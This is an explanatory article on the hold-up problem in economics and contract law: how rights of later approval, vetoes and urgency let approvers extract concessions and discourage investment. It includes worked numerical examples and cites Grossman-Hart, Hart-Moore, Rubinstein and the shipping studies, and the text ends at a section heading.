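# Hold-up of time-sensitive investments by those whose approval is needed afterwards

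## What is hold-up, and how does a right of later approval create it?

In economics and contract law, hold-up is a bargaining problem in which one party spends money it cannot recover and then has to bargain with another party who can block the payoff. The second party can therefore get better terms than the two would have agreed on beforehand. Economists developed the idea mostly for firms that supply one another, but it applies wherever someone can permit, refuse or delay a project after it has begun: a landlord whose tenant wants to transfer a lease, a city inspector, or a manager with a veto.

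The investor is the party that commits resources before it has approval. It may be a person, a firm or an AI agent acting for either. The approver is the party whose consent the investor needs to benefit from the investment. An approver who decides only after the investor has committed holds an after-the-fact approval right.

### A project that costs 60

Suppose a project costs 60. It yields 100 if the approver consents and 10 if the approver refuses, because it can still be put to a lesser use that needs nobody's permission. Consenting costs the approver nothing. The project is worth doing, since with consent it produces a surplus of 40.

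Now suppose the investor spends the 60 before asking for approval. The 60 is then a sunk cost, which the investor cannot recover. Consent raises the yield from 10 to 100, so it is worth 90. Economists call this 90 a quasi-rent, the gap between what a completed investment yields in its intended use and what it would yield in the next best one. The investor's outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement, is 10, and the approver's is 0. If they split the 90 equally, the investor pays the approver 45, keeps 55 and loses 5 overall. It still pays, because refusing would mean losing 50. An investor who foresees this never begins, and nobody gets any of the 40 net gain.

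If the two had bargained before the investor spent the money, the investor could have declined the deal and kept its 60. They would have had 40 to divide, and each would have gained 20.

| | Bargain before spending | Bargain after spending |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's outside option | 0 | 10 |
| What consent adds | 40 | 90 |
| Payment under an equal split | 20 | 45 |
| Investor's final position | +20 | −5 |
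| Approver's final position | +20 | +45 |

Only 25 of the 45 comes from hold-up, and the approver obtains it because the investor's spending is already sunk. The approver would have obtained the other 20 anyway by bargaining before the investor spent the money.

The equal split is a convention. Klein notes in *Asset specificity and holdups* that theoretical models often assume a half share. The share can decide whether the project goes ahead. If the approver could get only 40% of the 90, or 36, the investor would gain 4 and the project would go ahead. The investor breaks even when the approver's share is four-ninths. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the share, since any fraction of 90 is more than the same fraction of 40.

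The gap is so wide because the 60 went into something worth much more with this one approval than without it. Such spending is a relationship-specific investment, and how specific it is depends on the alternatives. The standard illustration is a printing press, from Klein, Crawford and Alchian's *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The press's owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. That leaves a quasi-rent of $3,000. But a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands, so the first can push the rent down only to just above $3,500, which puts $2,000 of the $3,000 at risk. At that price the owner no longer covers the press's fixed cost of $4,000 a day, but still does better than by moving it.

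The same goes for approvals. If a second office would approve the project for a use yielding 70, at no charge, the first approver's consent would add only 30. If they split that 30 equally, the investor would pay the first approver 15 and make a profit of 25.

### Where the idea comes from

Brooks's *The holdup game* traces the term "hold-up" to the armed robbery of rail and coach travellers. By the early twentieth century, Americans also used it more loosely for extortion that broke no law. In 1924 the economist John Commons used it for extreme bargaining that was legal but bordered on the immoral.

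The modern idea of hold-up starts with Goldberg's *Regulation and Administered Contracts* (1976), an article about the regulation of industry. Goldberg observed that a firm can pick among suppliers before it chooses a site for its plant. Once the firm has built the plant, its supplier is partly shielded from competition and can "hold up" the firm. Two years later, Klein and colleagues credited Goldberg with the idea and tied it to quasi-rents. Their article became the standard citation, largely because of its much-disputed account of General Motors and its supplier of car bodies, Fisher Body.

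The economist Oliver Williamson calls this change in bargaining position the Fundamental Transformation. In an overview for students, *Transaction cost economics* (2009), he writes that many bidders compete at the outset, but once the parties have made large investments specific to the transaction, only a few can realistically deal with each other. He explains in his Nobel lecture of the same year, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that this happens because nobody can move the assets to another use or user without losing value. For example, ten towns may compete for a company's factory, but once the company has poured the foundations, it has only one town to deal with.

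Lawyers use the word more broadly. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, applies it to any case in which a party accepts a very disadvantageous demand because it is in substantial need. In one of his examples, a towboat master charged $15,000 to tow a helpless barge for about a day, when the normal rate was $500 to $600. The barge's owner was desperate but had not spent money in reliance on that towboat. The economists' narrower sense requires a commitment, because the commitment is what moves the bargain from 40 to 90.

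### Asking first and asking afterwards

Hold-up differs from monopoly, though the two are easily confused. Klein and colleagues explain that a monopolist profits because rivals cannot enter the market, whereas a quasi-rent can arise in a market open to anyone, because an installed asset is expensive to move. The same distinction applies to approvals. Suppose there has only ever been one possible approver. If the investor asks before investing, the approver can demand at most 40, because the investor would refuse a higher price and lose nothing. If the investor asks afterwards, the approver can demand up to 90. The maximum rises even though the approver faces no competition at either time.

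Patents create a commercial version of this problem. Cotter, Hovenkamp and Siebrasse argue in *Demystifying Patent Holdup* that it arises because a patented technology becomes more valuable relative to its alternatives after people adopt it. A manufacturer who asks for a licence while the product is still a sketch can design around the patent, but once the factory is running, the manufacturer has to pay or retool.

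Investors sometimes commit before getting approval because they are careless or in a hurry, but often the approval cannot come earlier in any useful form. An inspector can't inspect a building before it exists, and a landlord signing a lease can't judge a tenant who will take it over eight years later. The parties could try to settle the terms of consent in advance, but they usually can't foresee what will matter. Their agreement is then an incomplete contract, one that leaves some later events or decisions unsettled.

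Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine under a long-term supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract doesn't define purity for all of them. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine's owner may be within its rights to deliver it. The two sides can renegotiate, but the plant is already built and has no other mine beside it, so the mine's owner can charge heavily for switching to cleaner coal.

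Hart traces the mine owner's power to what he calls a residual control right, the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. In the coal case, this right comes with ownership of the mine, and the veto arises only because the contract left a gap by accident. With a right of later approval, the contract or the law deliberately leaves a decision open and names the person who will make it. It may also leave open the terms on which that person will agree.

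Early bargaining can fix the problem even if the approver keeps its veto. Hart points out that if the parties can write the investment itself into a contract, one can compensate the other in advance for the later hold-up. In the 60/100/10 project, the approver would pay the investor 25 on condition that it builds. The approver later collects its 45, and each side gains 20, as it would have if they had settled everything at the start. This requires that an outsider be able to verify what the investor did. A court can check where a power plant stands, but it is much harder to establish whether the owner fitted a boiler well suited to a particular mine's coal. The remedy also requires an approver with the money and authority to pay, which rules out most inspectors.

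### Neither fraud nor a broken contract

Everyone in the example knows all three numbers. Nobody lies, nobody breaks a promise, and the project still fails.

Some economists have nevertheless described hold-up in terms of deceit. Klein cites Ronald Coase, who compared opportunism to fraud, and Williamson, who in 1985 defined it as self-interest seeking "with guile". Klein finds this misleading because, in his account, a hold-up requires only a change in market conditions that the contract doesn't cover and a party with too little reputation at stake to refrain from exploiting it. Williamson's later wording in the student overview is close to Klein's view. It describes opportunism as defection from the spirit of cooperation "in favor of the letter of the contract", which a party can do without breaching the contract.

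Some hold-ups do rest on a threatened breach of contract. Shavell recounts a case from 1859 in which a canal boat owner, hired to carry oats to New York, refused to release them until the shipper paid more than the agreed price. In another, from 1902, the crew of a fishing vessel in a remote part of Alaska threatened to quit during a short season, and got their pay for the summer doubled from $50 to $100. These threats are puzzling because a party that breaks a contract owes damages. Shavell suggests that the Alaskan crew probably had too little money to pay any. An approver's threat to refuse rarely needs such an explanation, because an approver that never promised to consent breaches no contract by refusing and so owes the investor no damages.

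Coase's more substantial objection was that people who expect to do business again usually don't exploit each other. Klein largely agrees. He argues that reputation and careful contract terms deal with most of the danger, and that hold-ups happen when circumstances change so much that concern for reputation no longer prevents them. How much this reassures an investor depends on whether the approver risks losing future business. A supplier who squeezes a customer may lose the next order, but an office that rules on one building permit for one family doesn't face that risk.

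### Four kinds of approver

A trading partner with a consent right is closest to the textbook case. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana, Inc.* (Supreme Court of California, 1985), a tenant wanted to sell his business, including its equipment, its improvements to the property and the lease. The lease required the landlord's written consent to the transfer. The buyers were financially stronger than the tenant and willing to accept the existing terms. According to the complaint, the landlord claimed an absolute right to refuse and demanded "increased rent and other more onerous terms" in exchange for consent. The improvements correspond to the 60 in the example because the tenant had already paid for them and could not take them to another landlord.

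A trading partner can refuse consent for reasons other than hold-up. In *John Hogan Enterprises, Inc. v. Kellogg*, a later California case, the court took from *Kendall* the rule that a landlord may withhold consent only on a commercially reasonable objection. It found for the landlord. The rent was tied to a percentage, and the proposed transfer would have left the landlord worse off than under its original bargain. An approver who loses 15 by consenting and asks for 15 is seeking compensation, and would also have asked for it before the investment was made.

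An investor who needs a permit after building usually has no alternative to the official who grants it, because it could choose among towns before building but afterwards only one authority has jurisdiction over the site. In a footnote, Klein and colleagues call the relevance of their argument to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". Unlike a landlord, who may lose rent by refusing a good tenant, an official may personally lose nothing by refusing a good project. An official also normally cannot charge whatever the permit is worth to the applicant, so any concession (anything of value that the investor gives to obtain approval) tends to take another form, such as a bribe, a favour or a change to the project.

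A platform that admits users falls between the two. The operator of an app store, for example, reviews software that developers have already written for its devices and can only partly reuse on a rival system. As a business, the operator may openly charge for admission, but because it deals with thousands of developers, it is more likely to change its fees or rules for all of them than to bargain with each. It also needs to keep attracting developers, which gives it a reason for restraint that a permit office lacks.

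The last kind of approver signs off on work inside an organisation. In Hart's variation on the coal story, the power plant's owner buys the mine and the mine's manager becomes an employee. If she then thinks of a way to run the mine more efficiently, she needs permission from her boss, whereas an independent owner could have gone ahead without it. Her boss can use his veto to take some of the gains, and instead of money he may want the credit, a favour or a say in her other decisions. The merger protects the power plant from hold-up by the mine but exposes the manager to hold-up by the plant's owner, so she has less reason to look for further improvements.

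## Why does expected bargaining lead people to invest too little?

The investor in the 60/100/10 project could only choose whether to build. Most investors also choose how much to put in, for example how carefully to design a building or how many engineers to assign to a product. Even when a project is still worth starting, the prospect of bargaining over it later can lead the investor to spend too little on it.

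The standard explanation, which economists call property rights theory, comes from Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). Earlier writers had argued that a firm could avoid hold-up by buying its supplier. Grossman and Hart asked what the purchase changes, since the supplier's former owner becomes an employee who is as self-interested as before. They concluded that it changes who holds the residual control rights, which in turn affects how much each side is willing to invest.

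### Invest, bargain, trade

The model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract that settles who owns which assets. Each then invests in the relationship, for example by working hard to set up a well-run firm. Each can see what the other has done, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract can't require a particular level of investment.

By the second date, circumstances are clear and someone must decide how to use the assets. The contract doesn't cover this decision, so each owner decides for their own assets unless the two managers agree otherwise. For example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The run will go ahead whoever owns the press, because both sides can gain from it. But a printer who owns the press can refuse to do the run, and so gets a larger share of the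 gain.

Grossman and Hart assume that both sides have the same information and that bargaining costs nothing. The managers therefore always reach the decision that is best for them jointly, given what they have already invested, so any loss comes from the investments themselves.

Grossman and Hart assume the two sides split the gains equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so each gets its outside option plus half of what the agreement adds. They expect their results to hold under many other ways of dividing the gains.

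### The investor's best choice and society's

Suppose an investment of i yields 20√i if the approver consents and nothing otherwise. Consent costs the approver nothing. Returns diminish, so the first 25 spent yields 100 and the next 75 yields only another 100.

Society gains from more spending as long as an extra unit adds more than 1 to the project's value. An extra unit adds 10/√i, which equals 1 when i is 100. At that level the project yields 200, for a net gain of 100.

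The investor pays the full cost of the investment but keeps only half of the project's value, or 10√i. An extra unit of spending brings the investor 5/√i, which falls to the unit's cost of 1 when i is 25. The investor stops there, even though another unit would add 2 to the project's value. The project then yields 100, which the two sides split equally. The approver gets 50, the investor makes a profit of 25, and the net gain is 75. If the investor spent 100, it would receive 100 and make no profit.

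Nobody gets the missing 25, not even the approver. An advance payment from the approver wouldn't recover it, because the investor could keep the money and still invest 25, and an outsider can't easily tell 100 worth of care from 25.

Grossman and Hart show that the loss disappears if a contract can fix either the investments or the later decisions. If the approver could commit in advance to consent at a set price, the investor would keep the whole value of each extra unit and choose 100. Option contracts use the same principle by fixing a price in advance.

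### Why control rights matter

So far the project has been worthless without consent. More generally, let V(i) be its value with consent and D(i) what the investor could get from it without any agreement. An equal split gives the investor ½V(i) + ½D(i), before subtracting the cost of i. The two conditions for the best investment are then:

- for society, V′(i) = 1
- for the investor, ½V′(i) + ½D′(i) = 1

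V′ and D′ are the amounts that one more unit of investment adds to V and D. The investor gives half the weight to what would happen without an agreement, even though, as Grossman and Hart stress, the two sides always agree in the end.

A control right encourages investment only if it makes the investor's outside option grow with the investment. Suppose the right lets the investor use the project elsewhere for half its value, or 10√i. The investor's payoff before costs rises to 15√i, so it invests about 56 instead of 25, and the net gain rises from 75 to about 94. If the outside option is instead a fixed 10, the investor gets 5 more from the bargain however much it invests, so it still invests 25.

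Giving control to one side takes it away from the other. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another only if control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's. If the decisions barely affect one side, the other side should make them.

Grossman and Hart argue that if one party held all the rights and promised to use them only when that helped everyone, no contract could enforce the promise, because residual rights cover exactly those decisions that nobody could specify in advance. An approver's promise to refuse only for good reasons is likewise unenforceable, unless someone can list those reasons beforehand.

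### How many people should have a veto?

Hart and Moore extend the model to larger groups and define ownership more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from using an asset. In their main example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. The skill has no other buyer, and the yacht's skipper is easy to replace. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, expects half of the 240, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns it, the chef needs both of them to agree, and owning the yacht entitles the skipper to a third of the gains even though he is replaceable. The chef would then get only 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, and so doesn't learn it.

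Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to divide the gains in larger groups. It gives each person the average of what they would add if everyone joined the group in a random order. When nothing can happen without every member's consent, everyone gets an equal share.

They then prove that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. Suppose two people have one. If the second gives theirs up, the first can use the asset without asking anyone, and everyone else needs one consent instead of two, so all of them have more reason to invest. The second person has no less reason than before, because they already needed the first person's consent.

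This table uses the 20√i project to show how quickly extra vetoes can reduce investment. Each approver must consent but invests nothing, and everyone gets an equal share of the project's value. The figures are rounded.

| Approvers with a veto | Investment | Net gain | Investor's profit | Approvers' combined take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 55.6 | 11.1 | 44.4 |
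| 3 | 6.3 | 43.8 | 6.3 | 37.5 |

When a second approver joins, even the approvers get less in total, because their larger combined share doesn't make up for the smaller project.

Hart and Moore also show that someone who invests nothing and whom the others could replace should have no control rights, provided that the parties can allocate control at random where they need to balance incentives. But someone without whom the asset is useless should own it, even if they invest nothing. The others have to bargain with that person anyway, so making that person the owner doesn't add another party to the bargain. The tycoon is in this position. An official or manager with a veto is usually more like the skipper, since the project needs their consent only because a rule requires it.

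These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that people invest in their own skills and not in the asset itself. If two people instead build a machine to sell and one of them owns it, the other has no reason to contribute, so joint ownership may work better. The model also assumes that adding people or assets to a group never reduces the return on anyone's investment.

For approvals, the most important assumption is that bargaining is costless and everyone has the same information. Under that assumption, the parties always do what is best for the group, so a veto never stops a bad project and only changes who gets paid. In practice, people often grant vetoes because they want someone to be able to stop things. *When Should Control Be Shared?*, a paper that challenges the conclusion that control should never be shared, gives the example of loan contracts that limit managers' ability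 to sell their company's assets.

Hart and Moore accept that hold-ups "may be good" if people would otherwise invest too much. Suppose that every unit spent on the 20√i project does 1 worth of damage to the neighbours. The best investment for society is now 25, which is what an investor facing one veto would choose. With no approver, the investor would spend 100 and do 100 of damage, which would cancel the project's entire net gain. But the match at 25 is a coincidence, because the approver would take half the value of a harmless project too.

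### When a boss can overrule a subordinate

Inside an organisation, an approver's veto can discourage effort even if the approver asks for nothing in return. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority who knows little about the options may do best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority.

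In their model, a boss and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. The boss learns which ones are good with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Both probabilities depend on effort. If the boss is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If she isn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, and he gets a private benefit b, such as more interesting work or better career prospects. His effort therefore makes a difference only when the boss is uninformed, and he works until

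(1 − E)b = the cost of a little more effort.

If his total cost rises with the square of e, a boss who is informed half the time gets half the effort she would get if she were never informed. As in the 20√i project, the person doing the work bears its full cost and expects only part of the benefit. But here the boss prefers another project, perhaps for good reasons, and extracts nothing from him. Low effort under a veto is therefore not by itself evidence of hold-up.

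The result applies to work in which the subordinate has to find something worth doing. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, such as checks for embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checks improve behaviour.

A veto can also affect what a subordinate tells his boss. If their interests differ enough, he is better off hiding information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him.

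Delegating the decision solves this, but the boss gives up control. Aghion and Tirole also consider a compromise they call "ex post validation": the subordinate starts without permission, and the boss can stop the project later at a loss to herself. She does so only if the alternative is worth more than that loss. This encourages more initiative than requiring permission first, though less than full delegation. As in a hold-up, approval comes afterwards, but here the early start protects the subordinate because the boss bears the loss from stopping.

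A boss can also hold back voluntarily. She can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, if she deals with many subordinates over time, or she can take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise. In the model, the best-run organisations are always overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to believe that a boss is too busy to interfere than to believe her promise not to.

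### What if investment continues during the bargaining?

In the models of Grossman and Hart and of Hart and Moore, investment ends before bargaining begins. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms. In their model, hold-up need not cause any underinvestment if the parties are patient enough.

For example, suppose the investor in the 20√i project stops at 81, where the project is worth 180. Both sides expect that if they don't agree today, the investor will add the missing 19 tomorrow, raising the value to 200. The approver can expect about half of that by waiting, so it won't take much less than 100 now. That leaves the investor with about 80, instead of the 100 it could have had by investing in full. Stopping early saves it 19 but loses it about 20, so it gains nothing. In the original model the approver would have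 borne half of the shortfall in value, but here the investor bears nearly all of it.

The argument works only if waiting does little harm, since otherwise the approver would lose too much by holding out for the missing investment. The investor must also expect to cover its costs. In this example it spends 100 to receive 100, so it would refuse to follow the plan if its share were slightly smaller. Che and Sákovics trace the remaining inefficiency to cases in which a party would lose by taking part, rather than to the sharing of gains itself.

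Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, reach a similar conclusion in a case where the usual model predicts no investment. Their seller invests in ever smaller steps, and the buyer pays for each step because the seller would otherwise stop. The same approach could help a developer who gets permission for a site one phase at a time, but not one who needs a single certificate for a finished building.

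Hart and Moore argue that one person should own assets that are useless apart, because splitting them gives each owner a veto. Che and Sakovics's *Contractual Remedies to the Holdup Problem* (2004) finds that separate ownership can be best when the parties can keep investing. The case against a second veto is therefore strongest when the investor has to commit everything at once.

### What if the bargaining itself is costly?

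In the property-rights model, approvers never refuse in the end, because both sides would lose by failing to agree. Real negotiations sometimes collapse, and *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) builds its theory on this risk. It assumes that the parties can contract over the investment from the start, which removes the problem that Grossman and Hart studied. But the parties still can't settle in advance how they will use the asset. When they bargain over that later, each side may commit itself to an aggressive demand in the hope that the other will give way, so they may fail to agree even though both know what is at stake.

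An earlier version of the paper, *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (2025), models this risk by assuming that bargaining between two parties who need each other destroys a fixed fraction of the quasi-rent, and that they split the rest equally. Suppose the fraction is a tenth. If a contract fixes the investment in the 20√i project at 100, the project's value falls from 200 to 180 and the net gain from 100 to 80. If the investor chooses the amount, it expects only 45% of the value and invests about 20. The net gain is then about 61, compared with 75 if bargaining destroyed nothing.

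A merger doesn't remove these costs. An owner can always order its preferred use of the asset, but it still has to bargain with its subordinate when the subordinate's preferred use would be worth more. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that if there is only one supplier, control should go to whichever side is likely to have the more valuable use for the asset.

Competition, however, removes the costs in their model. A supplier who makes an aggressive demand risks losing the business to a rival, so a buyer may subsidise a second supplier even when one could do all the work. The same reasoning suggests that a second approver can help or harm an investor. The investor in the 20√i project will spend close to 100 if either of two competing offices can approve it, because neither can charge much for its consent. If the investor needs both approvals, it will spend about 11, or less if the bargaining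 is costly.

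## How does urgency strengthen the party whose approval is needed?

Unlike the approvers in the examples so far, many real approvers can't refuse outright, because a law, a contract or a superior obliges them to eventually approve anything that meets the rules. But they can delay, and if the project is losing value, a right to delay can be worth as much as a right to refuse.

### What a day of delay is worth

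Take the project that costs 60 and yields 100 with consent or 10 without it. Suppose that, once finished, it loses 9 in value each day until the approver consents, as a cargo of fruit might. The approver must eventually consent but can stall for up to d days, and loses nothing by waiting.

If the approver can stall for up to d days, the full delay would cost the investor 9d. Immediate consent saves that amount, and if the two split the saving equally, the investor pays the approver 4.5d. The investor's profit is then 40 − 4.5d, which reaches zero when d is about 8.9. An investor who expects that the approver could stall for longer than that doesn't build.

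| Longest possible delay | Loss threatened | Payment for prompt consent | Investor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 18 | 9 | 31 |
| 4 days | 36 | 18 | 22 |
| 8 days | 72 | 36 | 4 |
| 9 days | 81 | 40.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 days | 90 | 45 | −5 |

After ten days the project is worth only 10, the same as it would yield without consent. The power to stall is then as strong as the power to refuse, so the payment is still 45.

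No delay happens in any row of the table, because the investor pays to avoid it. An approver that decides quickly may therefore still be extracting concessions. The payment depends on the daily loss as much as on the number of days. If the project loses 1 a day, the approver gains only 5 from being able to delay it for ten days. If it loses 18 a day, the investor gives up once the approver can stall for more than about 4.4 days.

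Urgency would give the approver some of this power even if the investor had spent nothing. Suppose the investor asks for consent before building, when the value is already falling by 9 a day. The investor can still walk away, so the most it can lose is the net gain of 40, which delay would wipe out in about 4.4 days. If the approver can stall for four days, it gets 18 whether the investor asks before or after building. If it can stall for eight days, it gets 20 from an investor who asks first and 36 from one who has already built, and only the extra 16 is hold-up in the economists' sense.

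### Who can afford to wait?

The equal split does not depend on how much each side loses by waiting. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, derives the split from those losses. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They can go on for ever, but each player values a share less the later it arrives. For example, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a share tomorrow at 0.9 of the same share today.

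Each player offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let u be the investor's share when the investor proposes, and v the approver's share when the approver proposes. If their discount factors are δᵢ and δₐ, then

u = 1 − δₐv and v = 1 − δᵢu,

which gives u = (1 − δₐ) / (1 − δᵢδₐ).

If delay costs the investor 9% a day and the approver 1%, the discount factors are 0.91 and 0.99. An investor who makes the first offer then gets about 10.1% of the pie, and one who has to respond first gets about 9.2%. This advantage from going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give the limit:

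investor's share = approver's rate of loss / (investor's rate + approver's rate).

If delay makes the investor lose value at a rate of 9% and the approver at 1%, the investor keeps a tenth. The investor's share would be close to zero if the approver lost almost nothing by waiting. If both lost value at the same rate, such as 9%, each would get half, however urgent the project was.

Rubinstein proves that under these assumptions only one outcome is possible, and that the players agree on it immediately. He counts only threats that a player would carry out. An approver can announce that its latest offer is final, but the investor will ignore this if the approver would do better to keep bargaining.

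The cargo of fruit lost a fixed 9 a day, which is worse for the investor than losing 9%. Rubinstein shows that when each side loses a fixed amount per round, the side with the smaller loss gets all or nearly all of what is being divided. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100, and the investor loses 9 a day and the approver 1. The investor will accept 9 less today than it hopes to get tomorrow, while the approver will accept only 1 less. Each pair of offers therefore moves the terms another 8 towards the approver, until the investor has nothing left to concede. An investor who makes the first offer keeps only 1, unless it has a better alternative to bargaining.

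### Outside options, deadlines and hidden urgency

An outside option helps the investor less in this model than under the equal split. Binmore and colleagues show that an option a player can take only by leaving the talks makes no difference unless it is worth more than the player would get by staying. An investor who expects a tenth of 100 gains nothing from an outside option of 10. If a second office would approve a use yielding 70, the first approver has to leave the investor 70 but can keep the other 30, compared with 15 under the equal split.

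The two answers differ because the bargainers in them settle for different reasons. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky compare bargainers who dislike waiting with bargainers who fear that the talks will collapse. If collapse is the main concern, the result is the equal split, and each side's outside option is what it would get after a collapse. If waiting is the main concern, the outside option only sets a minimum on what each side gets.

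The risk that talks will collapse can help the side in more of a hurry, because it threatens both sides. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each day that the talks break down and leave both sides with nothing. The effective rate of loss becomes 19% for the investor and 11% for the official, so the investor's share rises from a tenth to 11/30, or about 37%. The risk puts no such pressure on an official who wouldn't miss the payment.

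Deadlines can help or harm the investor, depending on what happens when they expire. Suppose the approver must consent for free after eight days, and until then the two sides take turns making one offer a day. The project loses 9 a day, and waiting costs the approver nothing. If it is the approver's turn with one day left, it can ask for 9, since refusing would cost the investor that much. The day before, the investor must offer the same 9, because the approver can wait for it. The day before that, the approver can ask for 18. The price rises by 9 for every two days of possible delay, so at the start it is 36, the same as under the equal split. Without the deadline, the approver would have taken nearly everything. If the approver made all the offers, it could ask for the full 72, and the investor wouldn't build.

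A deadline on the project itself has the opposite effect. If a stadium has to open on Saturday but the inspector doesn't have to sign by then, the investor can't wait for better terms. Whoever makes the last offer on Friday can claim almost all of the signature's value.

The formula for the investor's share also covers only two parties. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player version by the economist Avner Shaked, in which any division can be an equilibrium if each player loses no more than half the value between rounds. An investor who needs two separate approvals therefore can't predict its share from how impatient each party is.

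The discussion so far has assumed that each party knows how badly the others need a quick agreement. Rubinstein dropped this assumption in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), where one player doesn't know which of two time preferences the other has. The outcome then depends on what the uninformed player believes at the start, so an investor in a hurry has a reason to look relaxed, though this is hard once the other side can see the cargo on the dock.

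### Why do costly delays happen?

If both sides could foresee the outcome of a negotiation, they would agree on the first day and share what they saved. Yet real negotiations drag on, and both sides lose heavily. Some delay is possible even when both sides have complete information. Binmore and colleagues note that if both sides lose the same small fixed amount per round, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the two sides reject offers before agreeing.

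Another explanation is that bargainers can benefit from being stubborn. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a supplier who can adopt a cheaper production method before a buyer offers a price. The supplier either accepts the offer or names a higher price, and then each side holds out until one gives in. Each side has a tiny chance of being a bargainer who never gives in. Holding out makes this look more likely, so even an ordinary bargainer can gain by acting stubborn.

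Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 60 to make by the old method or 20 by the new one. If the buyer can see which method the supplier uses, they trade almost at once, at a price halfway between the cost and 100. The supplier earns 20 with the old method and 40 with the new one. If the new method costs 30 to adopt, ordinary hold-up keeps the supplier from adopting it, because it saves 40 but earns the supplier only 20 more.

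Now suppose the buyer can't see which method the supplier uses. It can offer 80, which any supplier accepts, or risk offering 60. A supplier with the new method accepts 60. A supplier with the old method would earn nothing at that price, so it has no reason to give in and demands the full 100. The buyer eventually pays, but only after a delay that destroys half the value of the deal. If the buyer gave in sooner, suppliers with the new method would demand 100 too.

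If the new method costs 30, the supplier can't settle on always adopting it, because the buyer would then always offer 60 and adoption would earn the supplier only 20. It can't settle on never adopting either, because the buyer would then offer 80 and adoption would earn it 40. In equilibrium, the supplier adopts half the time and the buyer offers 60 half the time. On average, missed adoptions cost 5 and delays cost another 5, which cancels the net gain of 10 that the new method could have brought.

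With these numbers, the problem arises only if the new method saves more than 20. If it saves less, the low offer isn't worthwhile for the buyer, and the supplier adopts the method almost whenever it should. Pei and Vairo conclude that making an investment more valuable can make it less likely to happen.

An approver that can't tell how profitable a project is faces a similar choice. It can ask for terms that any investor would accept, or for tougher terms that only investors with the most profitable projects would accept, leaving the rest to wait. But uncertainty about urgency alone may not cause delay. Pei and Vairo contrast their result with work by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in which only a bargainer's patience is hidden and agreement comes without costly delay. A patient investor still gains by giving in, whereas the supplier with the old method gains nothing.

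The evidence for this model is thin. Pei and Vairo point to pest-resistant cotton, which lowers farmers' costs but looks the same to buyers as ordinary cotton. In a survey in Pakistan that included large landowners, only 62% of those in Punjab province had adopted it. Pei and Vairo accept that lack of credit could also explain this.

In Rasmusen's simpler model, being tough wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the split towards one half. If a breakdown only causes a delay, the two sides still split equally, but sometimes after a delay.

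### Shipyards and cargo ships

Economists use the term temporal specificity for dependence on performance at a particular time. Masten, Meehan and Snyder introduced it in *The Costs of Organization* (1991), a study of naval shipbuilding. Workers have to build a ship in a certain order, so a subcontractor with an ordinary job can halt the whole yard by being late. The yard may be able to find another firm, but not soon enough to prevent the delay.

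Masten and colleagues compared the components and tasks that a shipbuilder handled itself with those it gave to subcontractors. The shipbuilder was more likely to keep work in-house if the work's timing mattered a great deal to the schedule, as one would expect if it feared being stalled. But a shipbuilder can also reschedule its own staff more easily than a subcontractor's, so the pattern doesn't prove that subcontractors would have exploited their position.

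Pirrong's *Contracting Practices in Bulk Shipping Markets* (1993) covers an industry whose physical assets are often easy to redeploy. A standard bulk carrier can serve many customers and sail almost anywhere. But if a cargo is ready today and the nearest alternative ship is two weeks away, the shipowner can hold out for a higher price. Likewise, if there is no other cargo nearby, the cargo's owner can hold out for a lower one.

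Pirrong compared how different bulk trades arrange transport. Where many interchangeable ships and cargoes were close at hand, the parties hired ships one voyage at a time. In trades with few alternatives, they relied more on long-term contracts, or the cargo's owner ran its own ships. This comparison better separates timing from physical specialisation, although some of the trades with few alternatives also used specialised ships. Both studies show how firms organise themselves when a delay would be harmful, but neither measured what anyone extracted by stalling. Both also concern trading partners, who are easier to replace in advance than a permit office.

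### The Alaska Packers case

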